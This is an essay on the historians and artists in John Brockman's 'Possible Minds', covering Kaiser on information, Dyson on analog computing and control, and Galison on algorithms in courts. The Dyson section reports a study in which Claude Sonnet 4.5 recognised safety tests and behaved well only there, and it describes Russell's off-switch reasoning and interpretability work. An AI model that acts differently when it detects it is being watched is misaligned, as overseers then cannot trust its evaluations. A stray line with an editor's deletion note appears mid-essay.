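# Humanities and Arts Perspectives in John Brockman's "Possible Minds"

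## The book, Wiener's cybernetics and David Kaiser's essay on information

John Brockman's *Possible Minds* (2019) is a collection of twenty-five essays on artificial intelligence. Brockman is a literary agent and the founder of Edge, an online salon for scientists and writers. He built the collection around Norbert Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). In that book, Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), warned general readers about what automatic machines could do to society.

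Most of the contributors are scientists, engineers or entrepreneurs, but five come from history or art. George Dyson, a historian of science and technology, writes about analog computing and about control that nobody exercises. David Kaiser, a physicist and historian of science at MIT, writes about what the word "information" has meant since Wiener's day. Peter Galison, a historian of science at Harvard, writes about the wish to replace human judgment with algorithms. Caroline A. Jones, who teaches art history at MIT, writes about artists who worked with Wiener's ideas. Hans Ulrich Obrist, artistic director of the Serpentine Gallery in London, collects contemporary artists' doubts about AI.

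Brockman describes the book's origins in his introduction. A pre-publication text with a different working title is public as Epstein Exposed's *Deep Thinking* (2025), a repost of a file that the US House Oversight Committee released. The wording of the printed book may differ. The project began in September 2016 at a hotel in Washington, Connecticut, where some of the future contributors met to discuss Wiener's book and disagreed about it. Neil Gershenfeld, who directs a laboratory at MIT, said he hated it. Kaiser remarked that physicists of Wiener's time could stack their entire main journal in one manageable pile, and he asked whether the present needed new metaphors. After further dinners and discussions, Brockman commissioned the essays and let each author decide whether to mention Wiener.

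A second gathering followed in Morris, Connecticut. Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference* collects fifteen talks given there over two and a half days. Edge released them one by one, then together over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2019. Dyson, Galison and Jones spoke, but Kaiser and Obrist did not. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was absent, commented that the new AI was moving so fast that claims about what it "cannot do" were out of date almost as soon as people made them, a point that applies to the whole project.

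### Why there are artists in it

The book's interest in art comes from Brockman's own past. In the mid-1960s he ran a festival of multimedia performance at the Film-Makers' Cinémathèque in New York, working with people such as Andy Warhol, Robert Rauschenberg and Nam June Paik. In 1966 the composer John Cage invited him to a series of dinners where they discussed Wiener, the engineer Claude Shannon and the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. At one of them, Cage gave him a copy of Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948). Brockman recalls that many of the artists were already reading Wiener.

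Arthur Solomon, a Harvard biophysicist and former colleague of Wiener's, read about the festival in the *New York Times* and asked Brockman to bring some of the artists to Cambridge, Massachusetts, to meet researchers from Harvard and MIT. Brockman calls the two days "an informed failure", in which the artists and scientists failed to connect. His lasting impression was of the first computer he had ever seen, which technicians in scarves and gloves were feeding with punch cards in a refrigerated glass room. The story shows that artists were reading about cybernetics decades before "AI art" had a name, though not that they understood it well. Jones and Obrist draw on this history.

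### Cybernetics, and why AI has another name

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, which means using the result of one action to correct the next. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off, which changes the next reading. Wiener saw the same loop in the living body, which holds its temperature close to 98.6 degrees Fahrenheit and regulates the salt and oxygen in its blood. Because the explanation applies to both wires and nerves, he felt free to extend it to language, law and government. The physicist Seth Lloyd, whose essay opens the collection, judges those wider applications an almost complete failure.

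Much of the early discussion took place at the Macy conferences, small meetings where mathematicians and engineers met with biologists, psychiatrists and anthropologists. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch wanted the meetings to discuss the mind and brought in the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead. The conferences ran from 1946 to 1953, after a preliminary meeting in 1942. The physicist Heinz von Foerster joined in 1949 and later edited the proceedings. Brockman incorrectly dates the first conference to 1942 and von Foerster's arrival to the mid-1950s.

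Von Foerster matters because by the early 1970s he was leading a move from the study of observed systems to the study of observing systems, which he called second-order cybernetics. Someone who studies a thermostat can stand outside it, but an anthropologist's questions change what the villagers she studies do, so a full account of the system has to include her. This idea had obvious uses for artists whose work changes when an audience is present.

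By then the word "cybernetics" was going out of fashion among people who built thinking machines. The computer scientist John McCarthy had used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer research project at Dartmouth College. Brockman attributes the new name to McCarthy's dislike of Wiener. McCarthy (1989), in his *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, gives both personal and technical reasons. He wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener "as a guru" or to argue with him, and he thought the cyberneticists' concentration on analog feedback was misguided. He describes the Dartmouth meeting as the first public occasion to stress that the way to AI was to program computers rather than build special machines, and says Wiener did not think in those terms.

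### The warning of 1950 and the revision of 1954

Wiener's politics, like his engineering, drew on the idea of feedback. In the first edition he attacked organizations in which all orders come from above and none return, an ideal he attributed to fascists, "Strong Men in Business" and governments. Such organizations have no feedback and use people as parts that carry out instructions. Wiener offered his book as "a protest against this inhuman use of human beings".

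Wiener's best-known warning concerns the *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. The phrase comes from Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948. Dubarle imagined a state apparatus that would gather data on production, markets and opinion, predict what people would do, and so become the best-informed player in every game. Wiener thought such a machine far too crude to seize power for itself. He feared that a group of people would use it to control everybody else, or that leaders would adopt political techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. He added that policy-makers on both sides of the Cold War were already doing something similar by applying game theory mechanically.

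Wiener published a revised edition in 1954, and Brockman mourns what it left out, though Wiener cut less than Brockman suggests. The revision keeps the pages on the governing machine and a swipe at Senator Joseph McCarthy. The main cut was the attack on the United States at the end. In the 1950 text, Wiener compared the FBI, as a political censor, to the Soviet secret police. He described a new "Inquisition of Teachers' Oaths and of Congressional Committees" and accused American conservatives of wanting to make the businessman's freedom supreme throughout the world. The revision also shifts the book's frame from protest to a more philosophical theme, the effect of statistical physics on modern thought.

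Brockman blames the changes in the revised edition on pressure from Wiener's peers. Steve Heims, a biographer of Wiener who introduced a 1989 reprint, suggests that the publisher might well have preferred a safer emphasis in 1954, the year of the hearings that branded the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer a security risk. Heims also notes that Wiener was busy with other work and took little interest in the revision, though he must have agreed to it. Neither cites a letter or a contract, so both explanations remain guesses.

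### Kaiser on two meanings of "information"

Kaiser finds parts of Wiener's book ahead of their time. Wiener foresaw machines exchanging messages with other machines, and he imagined sending an object's pattern down a line and rebuilding the object at the far end, which Kaiser compares to networked 3D printers. Yet many of the book's central arguments seem to Kaiser closer to the nineteenth century than to the twenty-first, and he traces the problem to the word "information".

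Wiener came to the subject through secrecy. He believed that the only true secret of the atomic bomb had been whether anyone could build one, and that after Hiroshima other scientists could retrace the reasoning. He supports this with his own experience in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, the chapter Kaiser quotes most. During the war, three military projects ran into the same integral equation. Because secrecy kept the teams apart, each in effect had to discover the solution afresh, and Wiener estimated the delay at six months to a year or more.

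More generally, Wiener argued that a good commodity keeps its value as it changes hands, and that amounts of it can be added together like sums of money. Gold meets both conditions, and electrical energy nearly does. He argued that information does not, because it is related to entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, and entropy is not conserved. Governments that stockpile information and companies that treat it as property are therefore making the same mistake.

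The link to entropy belongs to the theory that Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, worked out at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Shannon wanted to know how much capacity a line needs to carry messages accurately. The engineer must design for every message that might come, so what counts is the set of possible messages and how probable each one is. Whether they mean anything is, in his word, "irrelevant" to the engineering problem. His measure of the average information per message is

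H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible message, the sum runs over all of them, and the unit is the bit. For a fair coin each side has probability 0.5, and since log₂ 0.5 is −1, H = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit. Now take a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Heads contributes 0.9 × 0.152, or about 0.137, and tails contributes 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.332, which makes roughly 0.47 bits. The biased coin tells less on average because one could usually have guessed the result. (Kaiser describes the measure as the logarithm of the number of possibilities. That is the special case in which all of them are equally likely.)

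The amount of information in a coin toss stays the same if heads stands for a declaration of war and tails for a lunch order. The mathematician Warren Weaver made the same point in Shannon and Weaver's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949). Suppose a sender has only two messages to choose from, the whole King James Bible and the word "Yes", and both are equally likely. A single on-off signal is enough to pick one, so the choice amounts to one bit. Shannon also imitated English using statistics alone. He chose each word according to how often it follows the word before it, and the result included "attack on an English writer that the character of this".

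Kaiser argues that Wiener borrowed the mathematics but kept the older, humanistic idea of information. For Wiener, a piece of information had to differ substantially from what the community already knew. He complained that schoolboys dislike Shakespeare because they hear only familiar quotations, and that mass communication was producing work as bland as bakery white bread. He wanted writers and scientists to create because they could not help it. To Kaiser, this sounds like the Victorian critic Matthew Arnold and is closer to "body and spirit" than to "bit".

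I think is banned.

[The line "I think is banned." is a slip of mine, not part of the section; please delete it along with this note.]

The charge is fair, though the Shakespeare example supports it only weakly. Wiener equated cliché with low information, which is close to Shannon's measure, where a line the listener can predict also carries little information. Wiener and Shannon differ on nonsense. A page of random letters is harder to predict than any sonnet, so it scores higher in bits, but Wiener would have considered it worthless.

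Kaiser's summary also leaves out that Wiener gave information and entropy opposite algebraic signs. Entropy measures disorder and tends to grow, while information measures order and tends to shrink. Kaiser instead presents Wiener as holding that information, like entropy, cannot be contained, and he likens digital piracy to entropy spreading. Wiener's complaint about stockpiles of information was mainly that their contents lose value as the world moves on, and only secondarily that they leak. Even so, the physics does little to support his argument. The second law of thermodynamics applies to closed systems, and a secret goes stale because rivals keep making discoveries, which is a fact about research. The story of the three wartime projects supports Wiener's case better than entropy does.

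Kaiser thinks Wiener was wrong about information as a commodity, because Google, Facebook and Amazon collect vast quantities of clicks and "likes" every day and turn them into profit. Their example undermines any claim that nobody can hoard or sell information, but Wiener's claim was somewhat weaker. He expected Americans to buy and sell information, and said that doing so would lead them to misunderstand and mistreat it. Perishable goods also have markets, and a company that must keep gathering fresh clicks fits his remark that information is "more a matter of process than of storage". He did not anticipate how much money companies would make from gathering it.

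Wiener's question about meaning was different from Shannon's, and legitimate. Weaver separated three problems: how accurately symbols travel, how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and how effectively that meaning changes conduct. Shannon's theory deals primarily with the first. For the other two, Wiener proposed that meaningful information is whatever reaches a mechanism in the receiver that can act on it. A trained musician and a novice may hear the same passage of music, but only the musician has the mental structure to make sense of it. This definition has some content, although Wiener gave no general way to measure meaningful information. His mistake was to use a result about one quantity to settle the value of another.

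The same definition poses a problem for Kaiser's ending, where he hopes that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data, might become "the cultivation of meaningful information" in place of the pursuit of meaningless bits. A click that changes which advertisement a person sees next is meaningful by Wiener's technical test, because it has reached a mechanism that acts on it. The clickstream fails only Wiener's Arnoldian standard, under which someone must have had something worth saying, and Kaiser does not explain how an engineer would build that standard into a learning system.

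Reviewers had little to say about any of this. The extracts from *Foreign Affairs*, *Kirkus* and *Publishers Weekly* that Brockman reprints on Edge praise the collection in general terms. The philosopher Evan Selinger (2019) was more specific in *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*, an essay for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. He found Jones's chapter interesting for its account of paths that technology did not take, and credited Obrist with showing how artists' visual expertise can help people look at AI critically. But he thought the contributors as a whole said too little about art and nothing about speculative fiction, and he regretted that Brockman had not made political economy a priority. He did not mention Kaiser, whose essay is about who owns information and who profits from it.

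## George Dyson on analog computing and control without a controller

Kaiser's essay ends with the companies that profit from information, and Dyson asks whether anyone, in those companies or elsewhere, still decides what the information does. In *The Third Law* (2019), he starts from Wiener's worry that machines would take control. Wiener's warnings appeared just as the first stored-program computers came into use. The warnings seemed unfounded, because people wrote the instructions that these computers carried out and so were in charge. Dyson accepts this for digital computers, but he thinks another kind of computing, which nobody programs as a whole, has since developed on top of them.

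### Digital and analog

You can find the middle of a road by measuring its width in centimeters and dividing by two, which gives the answer to the nearest centimeter. You can also stretch a string across the road and fold it in half. The first method is digital because it turns the width into a number and works on that number in steps. The second is analog because the length of the string represents the width of the road, and folding it halves that width without any counting.

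More generally, Dyson writes, digital computing needs exact codes and corrects errors at every step, while analog computing tolerates errors. A digital computer's complexity is in its code, while an analog computer's is in the pattern of its connections. Both kinds of computing occur in nature. DNA holds a digital code, and nervous systems use analog computing to learn to control their surroundings without anyone having programmed them.

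Dyson then argues that although each phone or server runs ordinary digital code, a large network of them may respond to the overall flow of messages, much as a vacuum tube responds to a current and not to single electrons. "Bits are the new electrons," he writes. For example, a traffic service barely changes if one phone in a thousand fails to report its speed.

His colleagues attacked the distinction at the Morris gathering, where he gave the talk that Edge published as *AI That Evolves in the Wild* (2019). He said there that "domesticated" AI, the kind companies sell, interested him less than AI that evolves unplanned. The computer designer Danny Hillis asked whether he was making too much of continuous versus discrete. "Oh, I'm definitely making too much of it," Dyson replied. Hillis saw only an engineering choice between two ways of handling noise. Lloyd added that Shannon had settled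 the matter in the 1940s. Shannon's formula for a noisy continuous channel is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where C is the capacity in bits per second, B the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N the power of the signal divided by that of the noise. A telephone line 3,000 hertz wide, with a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, carries at most about 30,000 bits a second. A continuous signal therefore holds a finite amount of information, and so does the string, which stretches and has a thickness.

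Dyson also likened digital machines to the countable infinities and organisms to the uncountable ones, and said that nobody had proved the continuum hypothesis, the idea that no infinity lies between the two. In fact, Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that it can be neither refuted nor proved from the standard axioms. The comparison fails anyway, because the number of transistors in the world is finite however fast it grows.

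Hillis pointed out that "analog" has other meanings. It can mean that a computation has the same structure as its subject, as a map does. Whether the algorithm is separate from the machine or built into its structure is another question. Dyson's argument depends only on this last point, that some systems exercise control without a program anyone could edit, and does not require real numbers.

### From air defense to the search engine

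Dyson supports the claim with a series of examples of maps that came to control what they mapped. The first is SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), the American air defense network of the late 1950s, which needed a live map of all commercial flights to pick out hostile bombers. The map controlled very little by itself, since Air Force crews at consoles used it to direct interceptors.

SAGE "spawned" Sabre, the first integrated system for booking airline seats in real time. IBM supplied the computers for SAGE and then built Sabre with American Airlines. Dyson says that Sabre and its successors began to control where and when airliners would fly, but he does not explain how. Presumably airlines could see from bookings which routes were filling, and they moved aircraft and changed fares to match. But those airlines had managers, and American used its ownership of Sabre to list its own flights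 first on travel agents' screens until US regulators banned such bias in 1984.

The live traffic map best supports Dyson's case. Drivers get the map in return for reporting their own position and speed. When the main road slows, the map shows a quicker side road, drivers turn off, the side road fills, and the updated map directs fewer drivers there. This is feedback in Wiener's sense. Nobody decides how many cars take each road, since that depends on the drivers' own choices, but the company does decide that the map should favor the shortest journey over, say, the quietest streets.

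For his social network example, Dyson imagines a college handing out copies of a simple program and letting the students' connections update themselves. The model of their friendships then becomes the place where the students conduct those friendships. He evidently has Facebook in mind, but Facebook ran on the company's servers, and its engineers could change what everyone saw. In 2018 they reordered its main feed to favor posts that drew comments and reactions, and the company's researchers later warned that this rewarded outrage. The change shows that Facebook had the kind of control Dyson's example leaves out, though the company's failure to foresee the result gives his view some support.

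Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and another contributor to the book, also discussed social media at a public event for it. His theme, reflected in the title of the Long Now Foundation's *The purpose that we put into the machine*, was that the purpose we give a machine has to be the one we desire, "otherwise we're toast". This implies that somebody gave the machine a purpose, which differs from Dyson's diagnosis.

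The last link in the chain is the search engine. It collects questions and answers and weighs how they connect, because it cannot define what everything means. A page that ranks high attracts readers and links, which help it keep ranking high. In his book *Analogia* (2020), quoted at length in The Marginalian's *Trees, Whales, and Our Digital Future*, Dyson compares this to a dictionary, which over time defines the language it catalogs.

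Dyson had described Google's index as a map years before. In an essay that Battelle (2005) excerpted, he recalled the Dutch merchants of the sixteenth century and the "great wealth" open to "Keepers of the Map". In *Childhood's End* (2019), a New Year's essay for Edge, he wrote, "No one is at the controls." But he also wrote there that new gatekeepers rule a growing part of the world by controlling the flow of information. Both claims can be true if the gatekeepers own the system and collect the profits but can't predict what it will do, but then "no one" is the wrong phrase. In a review extracted on downes.ca, Selinger complains that most of the contributors hurry past "the supersized consequences of supersized corporate ambitions". The complaint fits "The Third Law", which never names a company that runs any of the maps it describes.

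*Analogia* places the idea in a history of four epochs: hand tools, machines that make machines, codes that copy themselves, and a present in which people are "still in the loop but no longer in control". Dyson says people now blame "the algorithm" when no identifiable algorithm is in control. The book also describes a network that had a clear controller, used in an 1886 campaign to capture the last thirty-eight free Apache. It carried Morse code by reflected sunlight across 60,000 square miles.

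### The three laws

Dyson credits his first law of AI to W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and cybernetician: any effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. Ashby's own law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), is narrower. Variety is the number of distinguishable states, and the law says that "only variety can destroy variety". Take a regulator with two responses to six possible disturbances:

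| Disturbance | Outcome under response 1 | Outcome under response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |
| 5 | e | f |
| 6 | f | e |

The regulator narrows six outcomes to three (a, c and e) by answering odd-numbered disturbances with response 1 and even-numbered ones with response 2. It cannot do better with any table in which no outcome appears twice in the same column, because each response then produces a given outcome for at most one disturbance. With two responses, each outcome can result from at most two of the six disturbances, so at least three outcomes remain. Holding the system to a single outcome would take at least six responses.

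Ashby's law concerns the number of disturbances that matter to a goal and the number of responses available, not how complicated the two systems are inside. A thermostat is far simpler than the air in a room, but with two responses, on and off, it keeps the temperature within a degree or so because almost everything else the air does is irrelevant to that goal. In the same way, a person with a working off switch can stop a machine far more complex than the switch. The law therefore shows that people cannot control every detail of a complicated machine with a few commands, but it does not show that they must lose control of the machine.

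The second law comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. In Dyson's version, the defining characteristic of a complex system is that it is its own simplest description. Dyson made a definition of complexity out of what von Neumann had offered as a conjecture about very complicated objects. In a 1948 lecture on automata, von Neumann observed that a triangle is easy to define, but that nobody could list all the ways in which people see one shape as like another. He suggested that the simplest complete account of that ability might be the wiring of the visual brain itself.

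Although an exact description of such an object may have to be as big as the object itself, a much smaller one can be good enough for some purposes. For example, engineers often train a small neural network to imitate a large one, and the small network reproduces much of the large one's behavior with a fraction of the parts.

The third law, which is Dyson's own and gives the essay its title, is that any system simple enough to understand will be too simple to behave intelligently, and any system complicated enough to behave intelligently will be too complicated to understand. The two halves are contrapositives, so they make the same claim. The law is a good aphorism, but Dyson offers no proof of it and does not define "understand" or "intelligently". The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and its builders knew what every part of it did, although they could not predict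 its moves. If Deep Blue's play counts as intelligent behavior and its builders' knowledge counts as understanding, the law is false. If either does not count, a defender of the law has to explain why, and the law may turn out to be true by definition.

The law's loophole, that people can build something without understanding it, is more important than the law itself. Dyson uses it to answer those who take comfort in the thought that nobody can build a superhuman intelligence before understanding intelligence. Brewers, for example, used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was. The argument does not depend on a law of complexity, and it is the soundest in the essay.

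### Whether anyone can prove an AI good

Dyson concludes from the loophole that "Provably 'good' AI is a myth" and that people's relationship with true AI will be a matter of faith. Brockman placed the essay directly after one by Russell, whose research program has the opposite aim. Russell criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* explains that people can seldom write the objective down completely and correctly. Russell proposes machines that are uncertain what people want and so have a reason to defer to them.

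Slides by Russell (2019) present this as a robot's choice between acting, switching itself off, and waiting for a person to approve or stop the action. Suppose the robot gives the action an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case holds, they will stop the bad action, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot therefore does best to wait and leave the switch alone.

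The result depends on the person's judgment. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e in both cases, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which falls below 4 once e exceeds one third. A robot that trusts its own estimate would then calculate that it does better by acting without asking. The theorem is correct, but it describes a real robot only if the robot and the person resemble those in the model. Russell acknowledged this gap in earlier slides (2017). He defined a formal problem, assumed a robot that solves it arbitrarily well, sought a theorem that people are better off with the robot, and only then proposed moving the framework "gradually towards reality".

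Later proposals have the same gap. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI keeps to the specification within the model. Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, another *Possible Minds* author, are among the coauthors. Even a rigorous verifier can miss a danger that the model omits. For example, a proof that a robot arm never leaves a marked area won't protect people if a worker has moved the markings and the model doesn't include the change.

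Dyson is right that nobody can prove in advance that a general-purpose AI will be good in every situation. But he treats faith as the only alternative. An engineer who doesn't understand the AI at all can still prove something limited, for instance that a small program between the AI and a chemical plant will never pass on a command to open two particular valves together. Most engineering relies on such partial proofs, together with tests and inspection.

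### Chips, language models and interpretability

*The Third Law* predicts that drones, autonomous vehicles and phones will drive the development of neuromorphic chips, which implement neural networks directly in silicon instead of simulating them. Such chips exist, but not all of them are analog. Intel's Loihi 2 imitates the pulses of neurons with digital circuits, and in 2024 the company combined 1,152 of these chips in a research system. Analog machines remain small by comparison. In 2025 Microsoft researchers described in *Nature* a computer that calculates with light and analog electronics, which they tested on tasks such as classifying simple images. The large AI models of 2026 run on digital processors.

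Those models nevertheless fit the loophole very well. A large language model learns from text to predict the next word or fragment. Its developers write the training procedure, which adjusts billions of numerical weights, but they don't write the rules the model follows. Dyson could reply that the hardware hardly matters. *Childhood's End* predicts "the assembly of digital components into analog computers", and a language model resembles one in that its abilities lie in weighted connections and survive small errors in the weights. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the thesis hard to refute, since almost any large network looks analog when described abstractly enough. Dyson himself counts whole economies as hybrid analog and digital computers, and governments tax and regulate economies even though nobody controls those either.

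Interpretability research studies how far people can understand such a model by reading its internal workings. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe the ambitious hope of reading a network as one reads a computer program. This is difficult because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. One neuron therefore contributes to several concepts, and strong connections can join concepts that never work together. The three Anthropic researchers studied these misleading connections in a model with a single layer.

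Two leading teams have scaled back their goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced that their group at Google DeepMind had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to narrower safety problems. Near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach to them, though they did not rule it out. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who leads the group, said the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead. A forum post, *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, quotes Nanda as seeing no realistic way to the "robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability", a point on which he and Dyson agree.

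In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic over the past year. One reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, so reading its written reasoning reveals less.

Partial understanding has still proved useful. Anthropic's Jacobian lens measures how small changes inside a model would affect its output to list the concepts active partway through a calculation. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the lens revealed a small set of concepts that the model can put into words and that carry its reasoning from one step to the next. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the readings, mainly by discarding data from noisy positions in the text.

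All this work benefits from the digital hardware that Dyson expected analog systems to overtake. Researchers can copy a model exactly, rerun it on the same input, and read or change any number inside it, none of which they can do with a brain or a city's traffic.

In his talk Dyson proposed his own test for machine intelligence, which a machine passes if it has the sense to hide how clever it is. He also said that people should not want proof. Something like his test has since come up in practice. Nanda and colleagues recount that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become good at recognizing them and choosing the most ethical action. When Lindsey's team found the internal pattern associated with recognizing a test and subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent. The team understood only a small part of the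 model, but that was enough to show that the perfect score was misleading.

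## Peter Galison on algorithms, courts and the history of objectivity

Dyson argues that people have lost control by accident, but Galison writes about people who want to hand decisions to rules because they think human judgment spoils objectivity. In *Algorists Dream of Objectivity*, he calls them algorists. They have a strong case, and much of it comes from psychology.

### The case for formulas

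An expert can weigh the facts about a person in their head, or a formula can combine the same facts mechanically. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, compared the two methods across 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole. Galison reports that the formula equaled or beat the expert in 128 of them. The formula won 64 studies, the expert won 8, and the other 64 were ties, meaning the difference was smaller than the gap between, say, 50 and 60 percent correct. Grove and Meehl credit ties to the formula because formulas usually cost less. In most of the studies the experts also had all the information the formula used and more, so a tie does not reflect well on them. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found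 that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average.

In the oldest comparison, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 3,000 parolees in Illinois and counted how many of 21 factors favored each one. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every parolee.

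Grove and Meehl accept expert judgment as a source of information, but they think a formula should combine that information. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, for example, a formula added up 30 ratings of each patient, some as impressionistic as a psychoanalytic character type. It correctly identified 90 percent of the patients who went into remission, compared with 52 percent for the psychiatric staff's overall opinion.

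Anne Milgram brought similar ideas to the courts. As attorney general of New Jersey from 2007 to 2010, she ran Camden's police department, where she found senior officers tracking crimes on yellow sticky notes. In her TED talk *Why smart statistics are the key to fighting crime*, Milgram said that data and analysis cut murders there by 41 percent, saving 37 lives, and cut all crime by 26 percent. These are her own figures, and she didn't say what period they covered or compare Camden with other cities. In 2012, after she left office, Camden recorded 67 murders, the most in its history.

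Milgram then moved to the Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy, where her team built a tool to help judges decide whether to release someone after an arrest. She told the story of Leslie Chew, a Texan who stole four blankets on a cold night and spent eight months in jail because he could not pay $3,500 bail. Her team collected 1.5 million cases, looked at more than 900 possible risk factors and kept nine, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. The resulting tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a new crime and one for the risk of missing court, along with a warning flag for violence. In an interview for NPR's *Anne Milgram* (2018), she granted that virtually all data is biased, but said the tool should be judged by whether it improved on the current system.

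Milgram does not fully fit Galison's definition of an algorist, as he partly acknowledges. She said she wanted to combine judges' instinct and experience with the score, not eliminate them. Grove and Meehl would have objected, since "We use both" is the first excuse they attack. They argue that when the expert and the formula disagree about a defendant, someone still has to choose between them.

### Three ways to draw a clover

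Galison bases his reply on scientific atlases, the books of standard images that show scientists what a skull, a cloud or a crystal looks like. The research behind it is in *Objectivity*, which Galison (2007) wrote with the historian of science Lorraine Daston.

In the eighteenth century, an atlas maker who found a caterpillar-chewed clover would draw a perfect one instead. When William Cheselden drew a skeleton in 1733, he viewed it through a camera obscura, then corrected faults such as a cracked rib. (The essay says he used a camera lucida, which did not yet exist.) Only people with trusted insight, such as Cheselden or Goethe, could work this way.

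By the 1830s there were many more scientists, and their ideal images contradicted one another. They responded with mechanical objectivity, the ideal of recording or deciding by fixed procedure, with as little human intervention as possible. They traced leaves, or inked them and pressed them onto paper, and later took photographs. They published images of lopsided snowflakes, and even left in the yellow fringe at the edge of a microscope image, though they knew the lens had caused it. Dynamist Blog's *The Nature of Objectivity* quotes Daston and Galison as writing that this objectivity "preached asceticism". But a blurry black-and-white photograph of a dissected body taught medical students less than a good colored drawing.

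The number of faithful pictures also kept growing. A doctor who wanted to know whether an odd skull was diseased needed an atlas of normal variations, which were endless. From the 1930s scientists increasingly relied on trained judgment, which is expert interpretation that people can teach and repeat but cannot reduce to explicit rules. Trained observers sorted the spectra of stars more accurately and consistently than any written procedure could. A famous atlas of brain-wave recordings promised that a course of several weeks would teach a reader to tell one type of seizure from another, when attempts to do so by frequency analysis were failing. Particle physicists found that they could not program a computer to sort certain tracks.

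Galison concludes that judgment is not "the discarded husk" of objectivity, because the sciences brought it back after trying hard to do without it. He also argues that mechanical objectivity is only one of several epistemic virtues, or qualities valued in the pursuit of knowledge, and that these virtues conflict. For example, an instrument built for maximum sensitivity often fluctuates too much for anyone to repeat a measurement.

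Galison (2019) gave the best illustration in *Epistemic Virtues*, his talk at the Morris gathering. He described the Event Horizon Telescope, a project he belongs to, which makes images of black holes from sparse and noisy data. The astronomers need some assumption about the object to get an image, but if the assumption is too strong, they see only what they put in. Choosing that assumption is a matter of judgment. To check its assumptions, the project divided its imaging specialists into teams that worked in secret from one another and then compared results.

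### Secret software and stand-ins for race

Galison's political argument is about programs whose owners keep them secret. He imagines one person sentenced to five years and another to ten for the same crime because of such a program. He cites the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, who argues in her 2018 article "Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets" that companies should not be able to withhold evidence from defendants as a trade secret. A judge can instead order the defense not to share the evidence.

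Galison compares the problem to an episode in physics. Just after the Second World War, Kodak and Ilford perfected a film that recorded the tracks of elementary particles, but they refused to tell physicists what was in it. The physicists could never be sure they fully understood the processes they were studying. They still discovered the pion on Ilford's film in 1947, because they could test a secret film on particles they already knew. A defendant usually cannot test a secret program this way, so Galison's argument is stronger for courts than for physics.

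Courts have not settled the matter. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let a judge consider a score from COMPAS, a proprietary tool, provided that the score came with written warnings and did not determine the sentence. Idaho passed a law in 2019 that opens pretrial risk tools to public inspection and stops their makers from using trade secrecy to block disclosure in court. In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defense access to the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA program, under a confidentiality order. In 2022, New York's highest court upheld a conviction although the defense had never seen the TrueAllele code.

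The secrecy argument does not apply to Milgram's tool, the PSA, which Galison discusses in the same essay. Its factors and weights are public, so a defendant could work out the score by hand. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) seeks to improve the PSA's rules while keeping them transparent.

His other worry, that a formula can use a proxy for race, applies to public formulas too. If people who live above 125th Street in Manhattan get longer sentences, he said in the talk, the address is just a proxy for race. The PSA ignores address, race and gender, but it counts past convictions, which depend partly on where the police look. Suppose one person in ten breaks the law in each of two neighborhoods, and the police catch half of the offenders in one and a quarter in the other. The recorded rates will be 5 and 2.5 percent, and a formula fitted to them will rate people in the first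 neighborhood as twice as risky.

Advancing Pretrial, which promotes the PSA, cites research in Fulton County, Georgia, that found no evidence that people of color scored higher than their actual outcomes warranted. But those outcomes include new arrests, so this kind of study cannot detect bias in the arrests themselves.

### What the trials found

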